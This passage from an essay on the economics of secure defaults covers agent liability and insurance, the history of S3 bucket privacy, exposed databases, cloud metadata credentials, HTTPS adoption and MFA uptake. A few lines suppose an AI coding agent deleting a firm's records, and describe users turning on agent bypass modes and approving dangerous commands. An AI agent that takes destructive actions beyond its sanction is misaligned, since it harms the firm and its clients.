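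The agency also proposed a policy statement on AI in July 2026. Nair (2026), in *The FTC's AI Accuracy Framework Could Turn Safety Guardrails Into Section 5*, warns that some safety features could count as deceptive under the proposal if an agent follows a hidden priority instead of the user's request. The article appears to be machine-written, so its reading of the proposal deserves caution. Even if that reading is right, the problem is concealment, which a vendor could avoid by telling the user when a protection blocks an action.

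Insurance could cover some of the firm's loss, depending on the policy's wording. Standard US general liability policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so they are unlikely to cover deleted records. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, has also offered optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. A cyber policy is more likely to pay for restoring data, but some cover only attacks or unauthorised access and might not pay here, because an employee gave the agent its access.

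Insurers could also reward safer settings. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. A discount for keeping the sandbox on would give customers a reason to care about the default. An insurer would need incident rates to set that discount accurately, and vendors have not published them.

### Fault, safe harbour or no-fault compensation

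Haykel divides proposals for dealing with harm from agents into three approaches: the stick, the carrot and the net. The stick is ordinary tort liability, which compensates victims and deters carelessness by making the responsible party pay. This liability raises s in the vendor's calculation, but only if claims survive the contract and the economic-loss rule. Court cases are also slow, and they are expensive relative to a loss of $50,000.

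A safe harbour rewards a company with protection from liability if it takes certain steps, such as publishing information or submitting to audits. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims involving professional users if the developers published technical details about their models. Supporters argue that companies will be more open if openness doesn't expose them to lawsuits. But D'Souza writes in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*, a summary of Haykel's findings, that the bills proposed so far might secure little meaningful governance in return for immunity.

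A safe harbour also does little for a vendor that already faces almost no liability. A company that owes at most $1,200 for the deleted database won't spend much to reduce that to zero. To change defaults, lawmakers would probably have to make vendors liable for more of the loss first, then shield those that ship with specific protections switched on. They would also have to keep the list of protections current, since defaults can change within months.

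The net is no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays victims without deciding who was to blame. The US compensates vaccine injuries this way, using a tax on each dose. A fund could pay the small firm and its clients much faster than a lawsuit would. However, if every vendor paid the same levy per customer, those with weak defaults would pay no more than those with strong ones. To influence which defaults vendors choose, the levy would have to depend on a product's default settings or its record of losses. Haykel favours combining the three approaches.

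A common objection to greater liability is that vendors would add warnings instead of improving defaults. Suppose courts made the vendor in the earlier example bear 20% of losses, and the protection would prevent all of them. The vendor would face $100 a year in expected liability per customer, so it would save money by spending $60 on the protection. But if a $1 warning persuaded courts to reduce the vendor's share to 5%, the warning and remaining liability would cost it only $26. The vendor would add the warning and leave the protection off, and customers and outsiders would still bear $475 a year in expected losses.

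The objection is strong where a warning or an informed choice is a complete defence, as it can be under New York's rule on optional equipment. It also fits vendors' existing contracts. More approval prompts could serve the same legal purpose by recording the user's consent, even though most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The objection is weaker under the EU directive, where a warning doesn't excuse a defective product, and under the *Restatement*, which doesn't accept warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

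US evidence law largely removes another reason vendors might hesitate to improve a default, the worry that the change would look like an admission that the old one was unsafe. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, though a court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the vendor disputes that. Under the EU directive, too, a later update does not by itself make the previous version defective.

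## How did cloud storage become private by default?

Cloud storage is an older case of a protection that began as an option and later became a default. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a storage service called S3, where customers keep files in containers called buckets. New buckets have been private since S3 launched in 2006, but mistaken access rules exposed data on hundreds of millions of people in 2017. AWS then relied on warnings and optional tools for almost six years before it began blocking public access to every new bucket by default.

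### How private buckets became public

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main ways customers could open a bucket to others. An access control list, attached to a bucket or a single file, grants permissions to particular AWS accounts or to a broad group such as everyone on the internet. A bucket policy is a separate document that can open many files with one line. A mistake in either could make a file public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says S3 has five ways to manage access, partly because it is older than AWS's general permission system.

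Some access options had misleading names. "Authenticated Users" includes anyone with a free AWS account, as Censys explains in *It's Raining Buckets*, though the name suggests a company's own staff. Customers also loosened the rules to get on with their work. The monitoring company Datadog suggests in *State of AWS Security* (2022) that teams do this after too many "access denied" errors. Programmers switch an agent to bypass mode in much the same way.

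In June 2017, the security company UpGuard reported that Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican Party, had left files on 198 million US voters in an open bucket. In July, UpGuard reported another open bucket, with data on millions of Dow Jones customers. A December leak came from the data company Alteryx, whose bucket held 248 categories of information on 123 million households, according to Trend Micro's *Data on 123 Million US Households Exposed*. The Dow Jones and Alteryx buckets were open to "Authenticated Users".

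Strangers find such buckets quickly. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) reports that 35 decoy buckets on each of three clouds drew unsolicited visitors within 24 hours. Nobody wrote data to those decoys, but *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) reports that visitors to its decoys downloaded, uploaded and deleted files. Some also tried to get into a server after reading about it in a planted document.

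### From warnings to a block

After the Dow Jones leak, Amazon emailed every customer with a public bucket and asked them to review it, according to the Australian security organisation AUSCERT (2018). In November 2017, Amazon added permission checks and a banner marking public buckets. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that none of this seemed to work.

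Cable and colleagues called a public bucket vulnerable if strangers could add files, delete them or change the permissions. The vulnerable share on AWS dipped in 2017–18 but began rising again within a year.

Cable and colleagues also found warnings that well-meaning strangers had left inside open buckets. Buckets with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as comparable public buckets to become private or disappear within a month. Those with older warnings were less likely to do so, which suggests that owners who don't act soon after a warning rarely act later. Many owners probably never saw the warnings, since 46% kept uploading files after a stranger had written to their bucket.

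In November 2018, AWS (2018) introduced Block Public Access, which overrides any access control list or policy that would make a bucket public. An administrator could apply it to a whole account, including future buckets, without having to find every faulty rule. Rapid7 (2018) reported that Amazon "highly recommends" the setting for new buckets, but it remained optional. The security company Netskope examined 1,143 AWS accounts and found that over 58% of buckets did not have it turned on.

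AWS later made the block on public access the default for buckets that people created by hand on its website, but not for those created by software, which large companies often rely on. In April 2023 it extended the default to those buckets too, as *Heads-Up* explains. If someone now tries to make a new bucket public through a policy, S3 rejects the request until a person with the right permission removes the block. Making a new bucket public therefore takes two deliberate steps, so one wrong line in a policy no longer exposes it. AWS also turned off access control lists on new buckets.

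AWS announced the change almost four months ahead because it would break some scripts. AWS (2022) expected only a "few applications" to need public buckets or access lists, and told the owners of those applications to update their scripts and templates. Some harmless scripts also failed, including ones that used an access list to mark a bucket as private, because new buckets no longer accepted lists. The rollout took about three weeks (AWS, 2023).

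### Did the 2023 default reduce exposure?

Several studies have measured how many buckets are public. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which covers thousands of the company's customers, is the most useful for the period after the change.

| Study | Sample | Public share of S3 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Continella and colleagues, February–June 2018 | 240,461 buckets found from outside | 14.2% listable, 11.4% readable, 2.7% writable |
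| Cable and colleagues, 2019–2021 | 2.1 million buckets on three clouds, found from outside | About 9% |
| Datadog, September 2022 | Buckets of more than 600 customers | 2% |
| Datadog, 2023 | Buckets of thousands of customers | 1.5% |
| Datadog, September 2024 | Buckets of thousands of customers | 1.48% |

The 9% is a calculation from the permission counts in *Stratosphere*, because the overall public share it gives, 13%, doesn't match its own totals.

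The 14% and 2% figures come from different kinds of samples, so the drop doesn't mean that S3 became seven times safer. Continella and colleagues and Cable and colleagues found buckets by guessing names and searching records of internet traffic, which turns up many buckets that serve public websites. Datadog sees all of its customers' buckets, including private ones that outsiders wouldn't find, and those customers already pay for monitoring.

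Even Datadog's figures don't give a clean before-and-after comparison. The 2022 figure doesn't account for Block Public Access, so it may include buckets that the block had already closed. The 2023 figure dates from after the change. Over the following year, the share of buckets with the block rose from 73% to 79%, but the public share barely moved. Most of the newly protected buckets would probably have been private anyway, and many of the public ones were probably old or public on purpose. The block may still have prevented accidents, but these figures can't show how many.

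Datadog Security Labs (2025) concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", and the evidence for this is stronger for Microsoft's Azure cloud than for S3. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023. Datadog found that the public share of Azure storage containers fell from 5% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. The decline coincides with the new default, but there is no comparison group, and customers were also becoming more aware of the problem.

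Leaks have continued. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, 2025) examined about half a million exposed buckets across four providers and found 215 leaks of working credentials, affecting 160 organisations. The security company Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Several years earlier, Cable and colleagues found a share of 10.6%. That share should have fallen if the new defaults had mainly removed accidental exposures, but the two studies probably identified sensitive data in different ways.

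### Is a public bucket the customer's fault?

Under its shared responsibility model, AWS protects the data centres, the hardware and the software that runs the service. Customers protect what they put there, which includes setting the access rules, so a public bucket counts as the customer's failure. In 2019 the research firm Gartner predicted that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025, a forecast that people often quote as a measurement.

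The claim is true in a narrow sense, because customers did open the buckets. But if their carelessness were the whole explanation, the service's design would have little effect on how often they made mistakes.

The comparison between clouds suggests that design matters. Cable and colleagues looked at private buckets whose permission lists anyone could read. On AWS, 636 of 11,753 such buckets (5.4%) also let anyone change the permissions, so a stranger could have made them public. None of the 114,817 such buckets on Google's cloud allowed this. Cable and colleagues blame AWS's complexity, since it had more than 100 permissions and Google had 14.

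A simple system can also be dangerous. Alibaba's cloud had only three access settings, but one of them let the public both read and write. Of the 123 public Alibaba buckets with readable permissions, 70 (57%) let strangers add or delete files, compared with 13% on AWS and 6% on Google. The Alibaba sample is small and the three clouds have different customers, so it's unclear exactly how much of the difference is due to the access settings.

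The trend over time also counts against an explanation based only on customers. AWS buckets created or updated in the past year were four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier, while Google's rate stayed fairly stable. Owners had more time to fix or delete old vulnerable buckets, which may explain some of the AWS difference, but that should have affected Google's figures too.

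AWS could also notice a mistake more easily than most customers could, because it could see every bucket's settings. It still took four months to warn Cable and colleagues about their decoy buckets, which strangers had found within a day. The shared responsibility model leaves the provider with a small share of the losses, as the caps in agent vendors' contracts do. People had the same argument over blame in 2024, when thieves broke into the accounts of customers of the data company Snowflake.

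### Databases without passwords

S3 buckets started out private, but early versions of MongoDB, a popular database, accepted connections from any network the computer was on and required no password. This was convenient for a programmer testing on a laptop, but on a server with no firewall it exposed the database to the whole internet.

In 2014, MongoDB's main Linux packages began accepting connections only from the same machine by default. In December 2015, John Matherly, founder of the search engine Shodan, still counted at least 35,000 open databases. Many ran newer versions, so their owners had apparently overridden the safer default, perhaps because their applications ran on different servers.

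Around the start of 2017, attackers began deleting the contents of open MongoDB databases and leaving ransom notes. They hit more than 25,000 databases within a few weeks. Some victims paid and got nothing back, because the attackers had never copied the data. Late that year, MongoDB extended the local-only default to every version, but it still did not require a password by default.

Elastic, the company that makes Elasticsearch, a database for searching text and logs, sold logins and encryption as an add-on from 2015, so users of the free version had to find their own way to protect it. In March 2019, Amazon and its partners released a rival version with free security features. Elastic made its own basic security features free two months later. The timing suggests that competition helped, though Elastic had also faced years of reports about exposed databases.

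Removing the price did not solve the problem. In July 2020, more than a year later, an automated attack known as "Meow" wiped thousands of open databases, most of them Elasticsearch or MongoDB. Elastic turned security on by default only in version 8.0, in February 2022. The software now creates a password and encryption certificates when it first starts. Users previously had to set these up by hand, which was probably much of the reason people skipped it.

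### Credentials on cloud servers

A server rented from AWS can request temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service and use them to reach the customer's storage. In the original version, a simple web request from the server was enough to get them. An attacker who could trick an application on the server into fetching any address they chose could therefore steal the credentials.

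In 2019, an attacker used this method to steal data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The S3 buckets holding the data were not public, so Block Public Access would not have helped. When US Senator Ron Wyden asked about the attack, AWS blamed a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured and permissions that were too broad.

AWS released a safer version of the service, IMDSv2, that November. It requires a program to first obtain a token through a type of request that a tricked application usually can't send. But new servers still accepted both versions, so an attacker could use the old one unless the customer had turned it off. Google and Microsoft enforced similar protections by default, which makes it harder to argue that AWS's customers alone were responsible.

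Adoption was slow. Only 7% of the servers Datadog examined in 2022 required the new version. The share rose to 21% in 2023 (Datadog, 2023) and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) puts it at half. The requirement therefore took about six years to reach half of the servers in a sample of companies that pay for monitoring.

AWS changed its defaults gradually during this period. In 2023 it required IMDSv2 in a new version of its Linux system and for some servers that customers started from its website. In March 2024 it let customers make IMDSv2 the default for all new servers in a region. These changes probably explain much of the increase, but Datadog also credits greater awareness, and its figures don't show how much each contributed.

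Some customers had older applications that could not use the new version, IMDSv2, but this doesn't explain most of the delay. In 2024, 70% of servers had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks, but just 32% required it. The owners of roughly 38% of all servers could therefore have turned off the old version without breaking anything they had recently used.

### Why old settings outlast a new default

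These changes took years, and they did not all reach existing installations.

| Protection | Available | On by default | Existing installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Block Public Access | November 2018 | April 2023 for all new buckets | Kept their settings |
| MongoDB listening only locally | As a setting in early versions | 2014 in the main Linux packages, late 2017 everywhere | Could keep an old configuration file |
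| Elasticsearch logins and encryption | 2015 for a fee, May 2019 free | February 2022 | On after an upgrade unless the operator opted out |
| AWS servers requiring IMDSv2 | November 2019 | In stages from 2023, still incomplete in 2025 | Went on accepting both versions |

AWS had a good reason to leave existing buckets unchanged. It can see that a bucket is public, but it can't always tell whether the owner wants it to be. Blocking public access to one that holds an online shop's pictures would break the shop immediately, and the owner would blame AWS, while nobody would notice a leak that the block prevented.

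The risk left by that caution depends on how long the old resources stay in use. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of S3 buckets without the block fell from 27% to 21%. At that pace the share would halve in under three years, but Tafani-Dereeper reports that adoption had levelled off by 2025. Companies replace servers more often than storage, but older servers were still much less likely to require IMDSv2. In 2024, 10% of servers more than a year old required it, compared with 42% of those less than two weeks old.

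Customers leave weak defaults in place as well as strong ones. Microsoft's Azure creates long-lasting access keys for new AI services by default, although keys that expire quickly would be safer. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using these services had not changed that default. But customers do change some defaults. Audit logs are off by default in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, which runs groups of applications, yet in 2024 almost three-quarters of the clusters in Datadog's sample had them on.

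Elastic, by contrast, required operators of existing installations to set up security or explicitly turn it off when they moved to version 8.0. Operators who never upgraded kept the old default.

Coding agents are more like Elasticsearch than a storage bucket in this respect. They update often, and a new default can apply from the user's next session, so a vendor doesn't have to wait for customers to replace anything. The risk comes from users' saved settings, such as the broad allow-rules that apply again when a Claude Code user returns to approval prompts.

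## How did encrypted web connections become normal?

AWS could make new storage buckets private by changing its own service, but no company could turn on encryption for the whole web, because each site's owner or host had to set it up. In 2015, Chrome loaded about 30–45% of pages over an encrypted connection, according to Thompson, Acer and colleagues in *HTTPS by default* (2025). The share reached 95–99% on most platforms around 2020 and has hardly moved since.

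A web address that begins with "https" uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts what the browser and the site send each other. Other people on the network can't read the traffic or alter it unnoticed. The site also presents a certificate, a file that links its name to a cryptographic key, so the browser can check that it has reached the real site. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. An observer may still see the site's name, as Felt, Barnes and colleagues note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017). Fraudsters can get certificates too, so TLS doesn't guarantee that a site is honest.

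### Why most sites left encryption off

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the 1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Site owners bore the cost, while much of the benefit went to visitors. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blames the slow spread of encryption on technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives".

The certificate alone could be expensive. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's Encrypt* that in mid-2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name, and $766 for one covering all of a site's subdomains. Browsers treated cheap and costly certificates alike, so sellers looked for other ways to charge more. Symantec, for example, charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate with a more modern kind of key. StartCom gave free certificates to non-commercial sites from 2011 but charged to cancel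 them. Many owners had to cancel theirs in 2014, after the Heartbleed bug exposed servers' keys.

Installation was often a bigger obstacle than price. An administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain name, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server, which alone often took over an hour. The process had to be repeated every year or so. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that administrators had configured only 45% of certificates correctly, and about 13% so badly that some visitors couldn't open the site. About a fifth of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them. Trying to encrypt a site could therefore drive visitors away. Many small sites were also limited by their hosting company, which either offered no encryption or, as the security researcher Scott Helme points out, charged extra for it.

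Site owners also feared that encryption would slow their sites. By the 2010s the extra computing was negligible for most sites, but the worry persisted. The technology site CNET expected harm to its speed, search ranking and advertising income. According to Justia's account of a talk at a Google conference in 2017, all three improved after CNET switched to encryption.

Advertising caused a more stubborn problem called mixed content, in which an encrypted page includes an image, script or advertisement that arrives unencrypted. An attacker could alter an unencrypted script and take over the page, so browsers block mixed content or show a warning. A newspaper therefore couldn't safely encrypt its pages until its advertising suppliers had encrypted their ads. Helme thought this was probably one of the biggest obstacles left for many sites.

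### Public scares and a small search bonus

In 2010, many sites encrypted their login page but not the pages after it. After login, the browser identifies the user with a session cookie, a code it sends with every request. An attacker on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy an unencrypted cookie and use the account. That October, the programmer Eric Butler made this old attack easy enough for anyone in a café to try by releasing Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that listed people logged in nearby and opened their accounts with a double-click.

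Google encrypted Gmail by default in January 2010. Facebook and Twitter added encryption as an opt-in setting in early 2011, a few months after Firesheep. Twitter made it the default about a year later, and Facebook did so after about two and a half years.

From June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that the US National Security Agency and its partners were collecting internet traffic in bulk. Other reports described internet providers inserting advertisements and tracking codes into customers' traffic. Felt and colleagues credit such revelations with starting an industry-wide push for encryption. The revelations also made it harder to argue that only banks and shops needed encryption. But the disclosures can't explain everything that followed, because two teams had been working on free automated certificates since 2012 and joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden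 story.

In August 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. This gave site owners a commercial reason to encrypt, though Google called the signal "very lightweight". In *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, write only that the change "presumably" helped.

### Certificates that install themselves

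Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority that grew out of those two teams, opened to the public in December 2015. It is a nonprofit, charges nothing, and issues routine certificates without human effort. A program on the site's server requests a certificate for, say, example.com. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, and the program places it at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the value, which proves that whoever runs the program controls the site, and signs the certificate. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires. Let's Encrypt limits certificates to 90 days to encourage sites to automate renewal, since few people would want to renew by hand four times a year.

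Aas and colleagues, who include the founders of Let's Encrypt, argue that making certificates free and automating them depended on each other. An authority that gives away millions of certificates can't pay staff to check each one, and a hosting company can't easily automate getting millions of them if each requires a payment. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt spent only about $3 million in 2018, and by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates.

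Automation also let hosting companies turn encryption on for all their customers. Cloudflare, which sits between sites and their visitors, did so for its free customers in 2014 with certificates from other authorities, and WordPress.com did so for all its sites in 2016. Wix also encrypts all its customers' sites, so their owners don't need to know what a certificate is. By 2019 about 200 hosting providers had built in Let's Encrypt. One of them, the company behind Bluehost and HostGator, accounted for 27% of the live domain names that used Let's Encrypt certificates.

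Many site owners, or the people who ran their servers, chose encryption themselves instead of getting it by default from a host. Aas and colleagues estimate that the largest providers that turned on encryption for every customer accounted for only about a third of the domain names with Let's Encrypt certificates.

### Browsers made unencrypted sites look worse

Browser makers also began to withhold features from unencrypted pages. In April 2016, Chrome stopped letting such pages request a visitor's location. Chrome and Firefox required encryption for service workers, which let a site work offline. Major browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, only on encrypted connections, so a site that avoided encryption for speed could end up slower.

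In January 2017, Chrome began marking unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number. It extended the label to pages where visitors typed anything that October, and to every unencrypted page in July 2018.

The "Not secure" label was a weak warning to visitors. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people overlook it and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. The label may have worked better on site owners, who didn't want customers to see it beside their company's name.

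### How far encryption spread

Google (2016) reported that desktop Chrome users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs Let's Encrypt, gives figures for Firefox in a ten-year review (ISRG, 2025), and Mozilla (2025) has published its own measurements.

| Share of page loads over HTTPS | Early figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, all sites (Thompson and colleagues) | 30–45% in 2015 | 84% on Linux, 95% on Windows (2025) |
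| Chrome, public sites only (Thompson and colleagues) | – | 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac (2025) |
| Firefox, worldwide (ISRG) | Below 30% | About 80% (2025) |
| Firefox, United States (ISRG) | – | Close to 95% (2025) |
| Firefox, worldwide (Mozilla) | – | About 92% (early 2025) |

The two worldwide Firefox figures conflict, and neither source explains why. Much of the unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so no authority can certify who owns it. In Mozilla's data, 5.5% of page loads went to local addresses like this and 2.4% to unencrypted public sites. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts the encrypted share of all requests on Cloudflare's network, including those from bots, at 95.1%.

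Small differences between such figures mean little, because the counting method affects them so much. Felt and colleagues describe two people who run the same encrypted Google search and read the same nine unencrypted results. Encrypted pages make up 10% of page loads for the person who opens each result in a new tab, but 50% for the person who returns to Google with the "back" button after each one.

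### Different causes for large and small sites

Felt and colleagues combined browser statistics with scans of websites. Among 100 top sites not owned by Google, the share that sent visitors to an encrypted version by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Among roughly a million sites, most of them much less popular, it rose from 5% to 10% in ten months. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to public demand and the wish to use features that require HTTPS. They attribute the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace.

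Those explanations are plausible, but Felt and colleagues didn't test them. Several changes overlapped, and most reached the whole world at once, which left no comparison group. National differences show that other things mattered too. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted in the United States but only 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea, although the same browser and free certificates were available in all three countries.

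Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 (44%) to 20,362 (14%). By the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those had been unencrypted before, more than 11,000 others must have started encrypting with a different authority's certificate. Aas and colleagues report that 75% of the sites using Let's Encrypt had previously encrypted with a competitor's certificate, so the true number is probably much higher.

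The difference between sites and traffic is larger still. In early 2019, Let's Encrypt supplied more than half of all valid certificates, but that September it accounted for only 3.7% of the secure connections that users of Firefox's test version opened. Most of the growth in encrypted browsing must have come from big sites that bought certificates elsewhere. Companies like Facebook could always afford $178, so free certificates probably did little to persuade them. Embarrassment, surveillance fears and browser pressure are better explanations.

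Desktop Chrome passed the halfway mark by November 2016, two months before the first "Not secure" label appeared. Google had announced the label that September, so some site owners may have acted early, but most of the growth up to November had other causes.

### DNSSEC: little pressure and little use

DNSSEC, another web protection, never caught on in the same way. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a server, and DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that software can detect a forged one. The operators of the system's central directory began signing it in 2010, five years before Let's Encrypt opened, yet only a few percent of .com names use DNSSEC today. Browsers neither label sites without DNSSEC nor withhold features from them, so visitors see no difference, but a mistake in setting it up can make a site unreachable.

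Aas and colleagues discuss a related standard, DANE, published in 2012, which lets a site vouch for its own key through DNSSEC without buying a certificate. DANE removed the fee three years before Let's Encrypt did, but almost no sites adopted it for the web. No major browser supported it, so sites gained nothing by using it, and because so few sites used it, browser makers had little reason to add support. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, vouched for its certificates from the start.

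The comparison isn't perfect, because DNSSEC is harder to run than an automated certificate and adds less once a site has HTTPS. An impostor who forges the address still lacks a valid certificate. DNSSEC has also spread without browser pressure in some places. The Dutch registry gave discounts to companies that signed their customers' domain names, and more than half of .nl names now have DNSSEC.

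The evidence suggests that visible pressure led most large sites, which could already afford encryption, to adopt it. Cheaper setup made encryption possible for small sites, and their hosts often turned it on by default. In the earlier formula, Let's Encrypt lowered C, the cost of providing the protection, while search ranking and browser labels raised R, the revenue from having it.

### The last few percent

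Opt-in settings did little for people visiting the sites that remained unencrypted. In 2020, Mozilla added a strict mode to Firefox that asks for permission before opening an unencrypted page, but fewer than 1% of users turn it on.

In March 2025, Mozilla made a milder version the default. Firefox now tries the encrypted address first and, if that fails, falls back to the unencrypted one without showing a warning. Mozilla estimates that encrypted requests rose by at least 1.5%. But an attacker who can block the encrypted connection can still force the browser onto the unencrypted one. Mozilla accepts that the feature stops only passive monitoring, not active attackers.

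Google chose a default that interrupts people. Chrome had offered an opt-in warning before unencrypted sites since 2022. In April 2026, Google planned to turn the warning on for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's Enhanced Protection, and in October it did so for everyone. Chrome now asks before it connects to an unencrypted public site, though users can switch the warning off in settings. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that Chrome doesn't ask again about an approved site unless the user stays away for at least two weeks, and that it exempts private addresses such as home routers.

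Before the change, Google tested the warning on a small share of users and contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. Many of them used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, which was easy to fix. In early data from the rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Google made its permission prompt the default only once it would rarely appear. Makers of coding agents instead started with prompts for ordinary commands, then looked for ways to remove them once users had stopped reading them.

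Visitors also lost almost nothing when a site adopted encryption, an advantage that agent protections often lack. Pages looked the same and loaded about as fast, and no one had to approve anything. The exceptions were mostly people with old devices that can't handle modern encryption, and companies that had been reading or altering other people's traffic. A sandbox, by contrast, can stop an agent from downloading a package that a programmer needs. People were much less patient with encryption when it did get in the way. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that about two million people had ever turned on Firefox's strict mode, and about a third of them later turned it off.

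## Why did so few people use multi-factor authentication until it was required?

Website encryption requires no effort from visitors, but multi-factor authentication (MFA) adds a step when users log in. A factor is one kind of evidence of identity: something the user knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. MFA requires at least two kinds, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Usually the user enters a password and then types a code from a text message or app, or taps "approve" on a phone. Companies also call this two-factor authentication or two-step verification.

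*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, estimates that attackers broke into about 1% of its business customers' accounts without MFA and 0.008% of those with it, a reduction of 99.2%. The researchers started with accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of the logs and confirmed 15,195 break-ins at accounts without MFA and 1,525 at accounts with it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of break-ins the specialists had caught, and scaled up the counts.

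The exact figure is uncertain because the specialists caught only about 0.2% of the estimated break-ins at accounts without MFA, so each confirmed case represents several hundred others. Organisations that turn on MFA probably also take more care in other ways, which could also affect the figure.

Accounts with leaked passwords provide more direct evidence. Attackers tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts with MFA, and MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's app. Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

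### Free, available and mostly unused

Google introduced MFA for Gmail in 2011. Seven years later, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, according to Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018). On Twitter, 2.3% of active accounts used MFA in the second half of 2020, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* cites research by Google and the University of California which found that even after recovering a hijacked Gmail account, only 3.1% of users turned on MFA.

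Price explains little of the low use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). In 2017, only 0.7% of monthly users of Microsoft's business login service used MFA. Microsoft made it free for every business customer in 2018, and over the next year the share rose to 1.8%. At that pace, full adoption would have taken about 90 more years.

Other Microsoft figures are higher. Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, said about 9% of users in organisations used multi-factor authentication (Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*). WeLiveSecurity (2020) reports 11% of enterprise accounts around the same time, and Microsoft (2022) reports 22% of customers in December 2021. Microsoft evidently counted in different ways, but on every measure most customers did not use multi-factor authentication.

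Companies were afraid to require MFA. In 2018 the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said Google had not made it mandatory because of usability, and asked how many people a requirement would drive away, according to The Washington Times (2018). For business accounts, administrators made the decision, and they were also afraid to require MFA and short of money and staff. Weinert wrote that small businesses mainly want to get their email working and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked", though the Gmail figure suggests that many wouldn't do so even after being hacked.

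Users themselves were reluctant to adopt MFA, though their worries were partly mistaken. *Evaluating User Perception of Multi-Factor Authentication* (Das, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 57 studies of users and found low adoption, with widespread avoidance where MFA was compulsory. At Carnegie Mellon University, only 75% of staff had enrolled by a compulsory deadline, according to *Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation* (2020). Before enrolling, people there worried about inconvenience and lost time, but afterwards they tended to find MFA easy, which people who put off enrolling had no chance to discover.

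Herley's reasoning about security advice suggests that MFA is worth the trouble if a service rarely asks for it. The estimate by Meyer and colleagues for unprotected accounts implies a break-in risk of about 2.4% a year. If a user loses ten hours to a break-in, the average loss is about 14 minutes a year, enough to justify one 15-second check a week. A service that asks several times a day would take more of its users' time than it saves.

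### How defaults change what people do

If most people don't strongly object to MFA but never get round to setting it up, the default should matter a great deal. The best-known evidence for this comes from pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied the 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan, at a large American health and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or phone to join. After that, the company enrolled new staff automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment. They could leave or change the settings at any time. The study compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before, who could join on almost the same terms but had to sign up.

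Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found participation above 85% at all three firms they studied.

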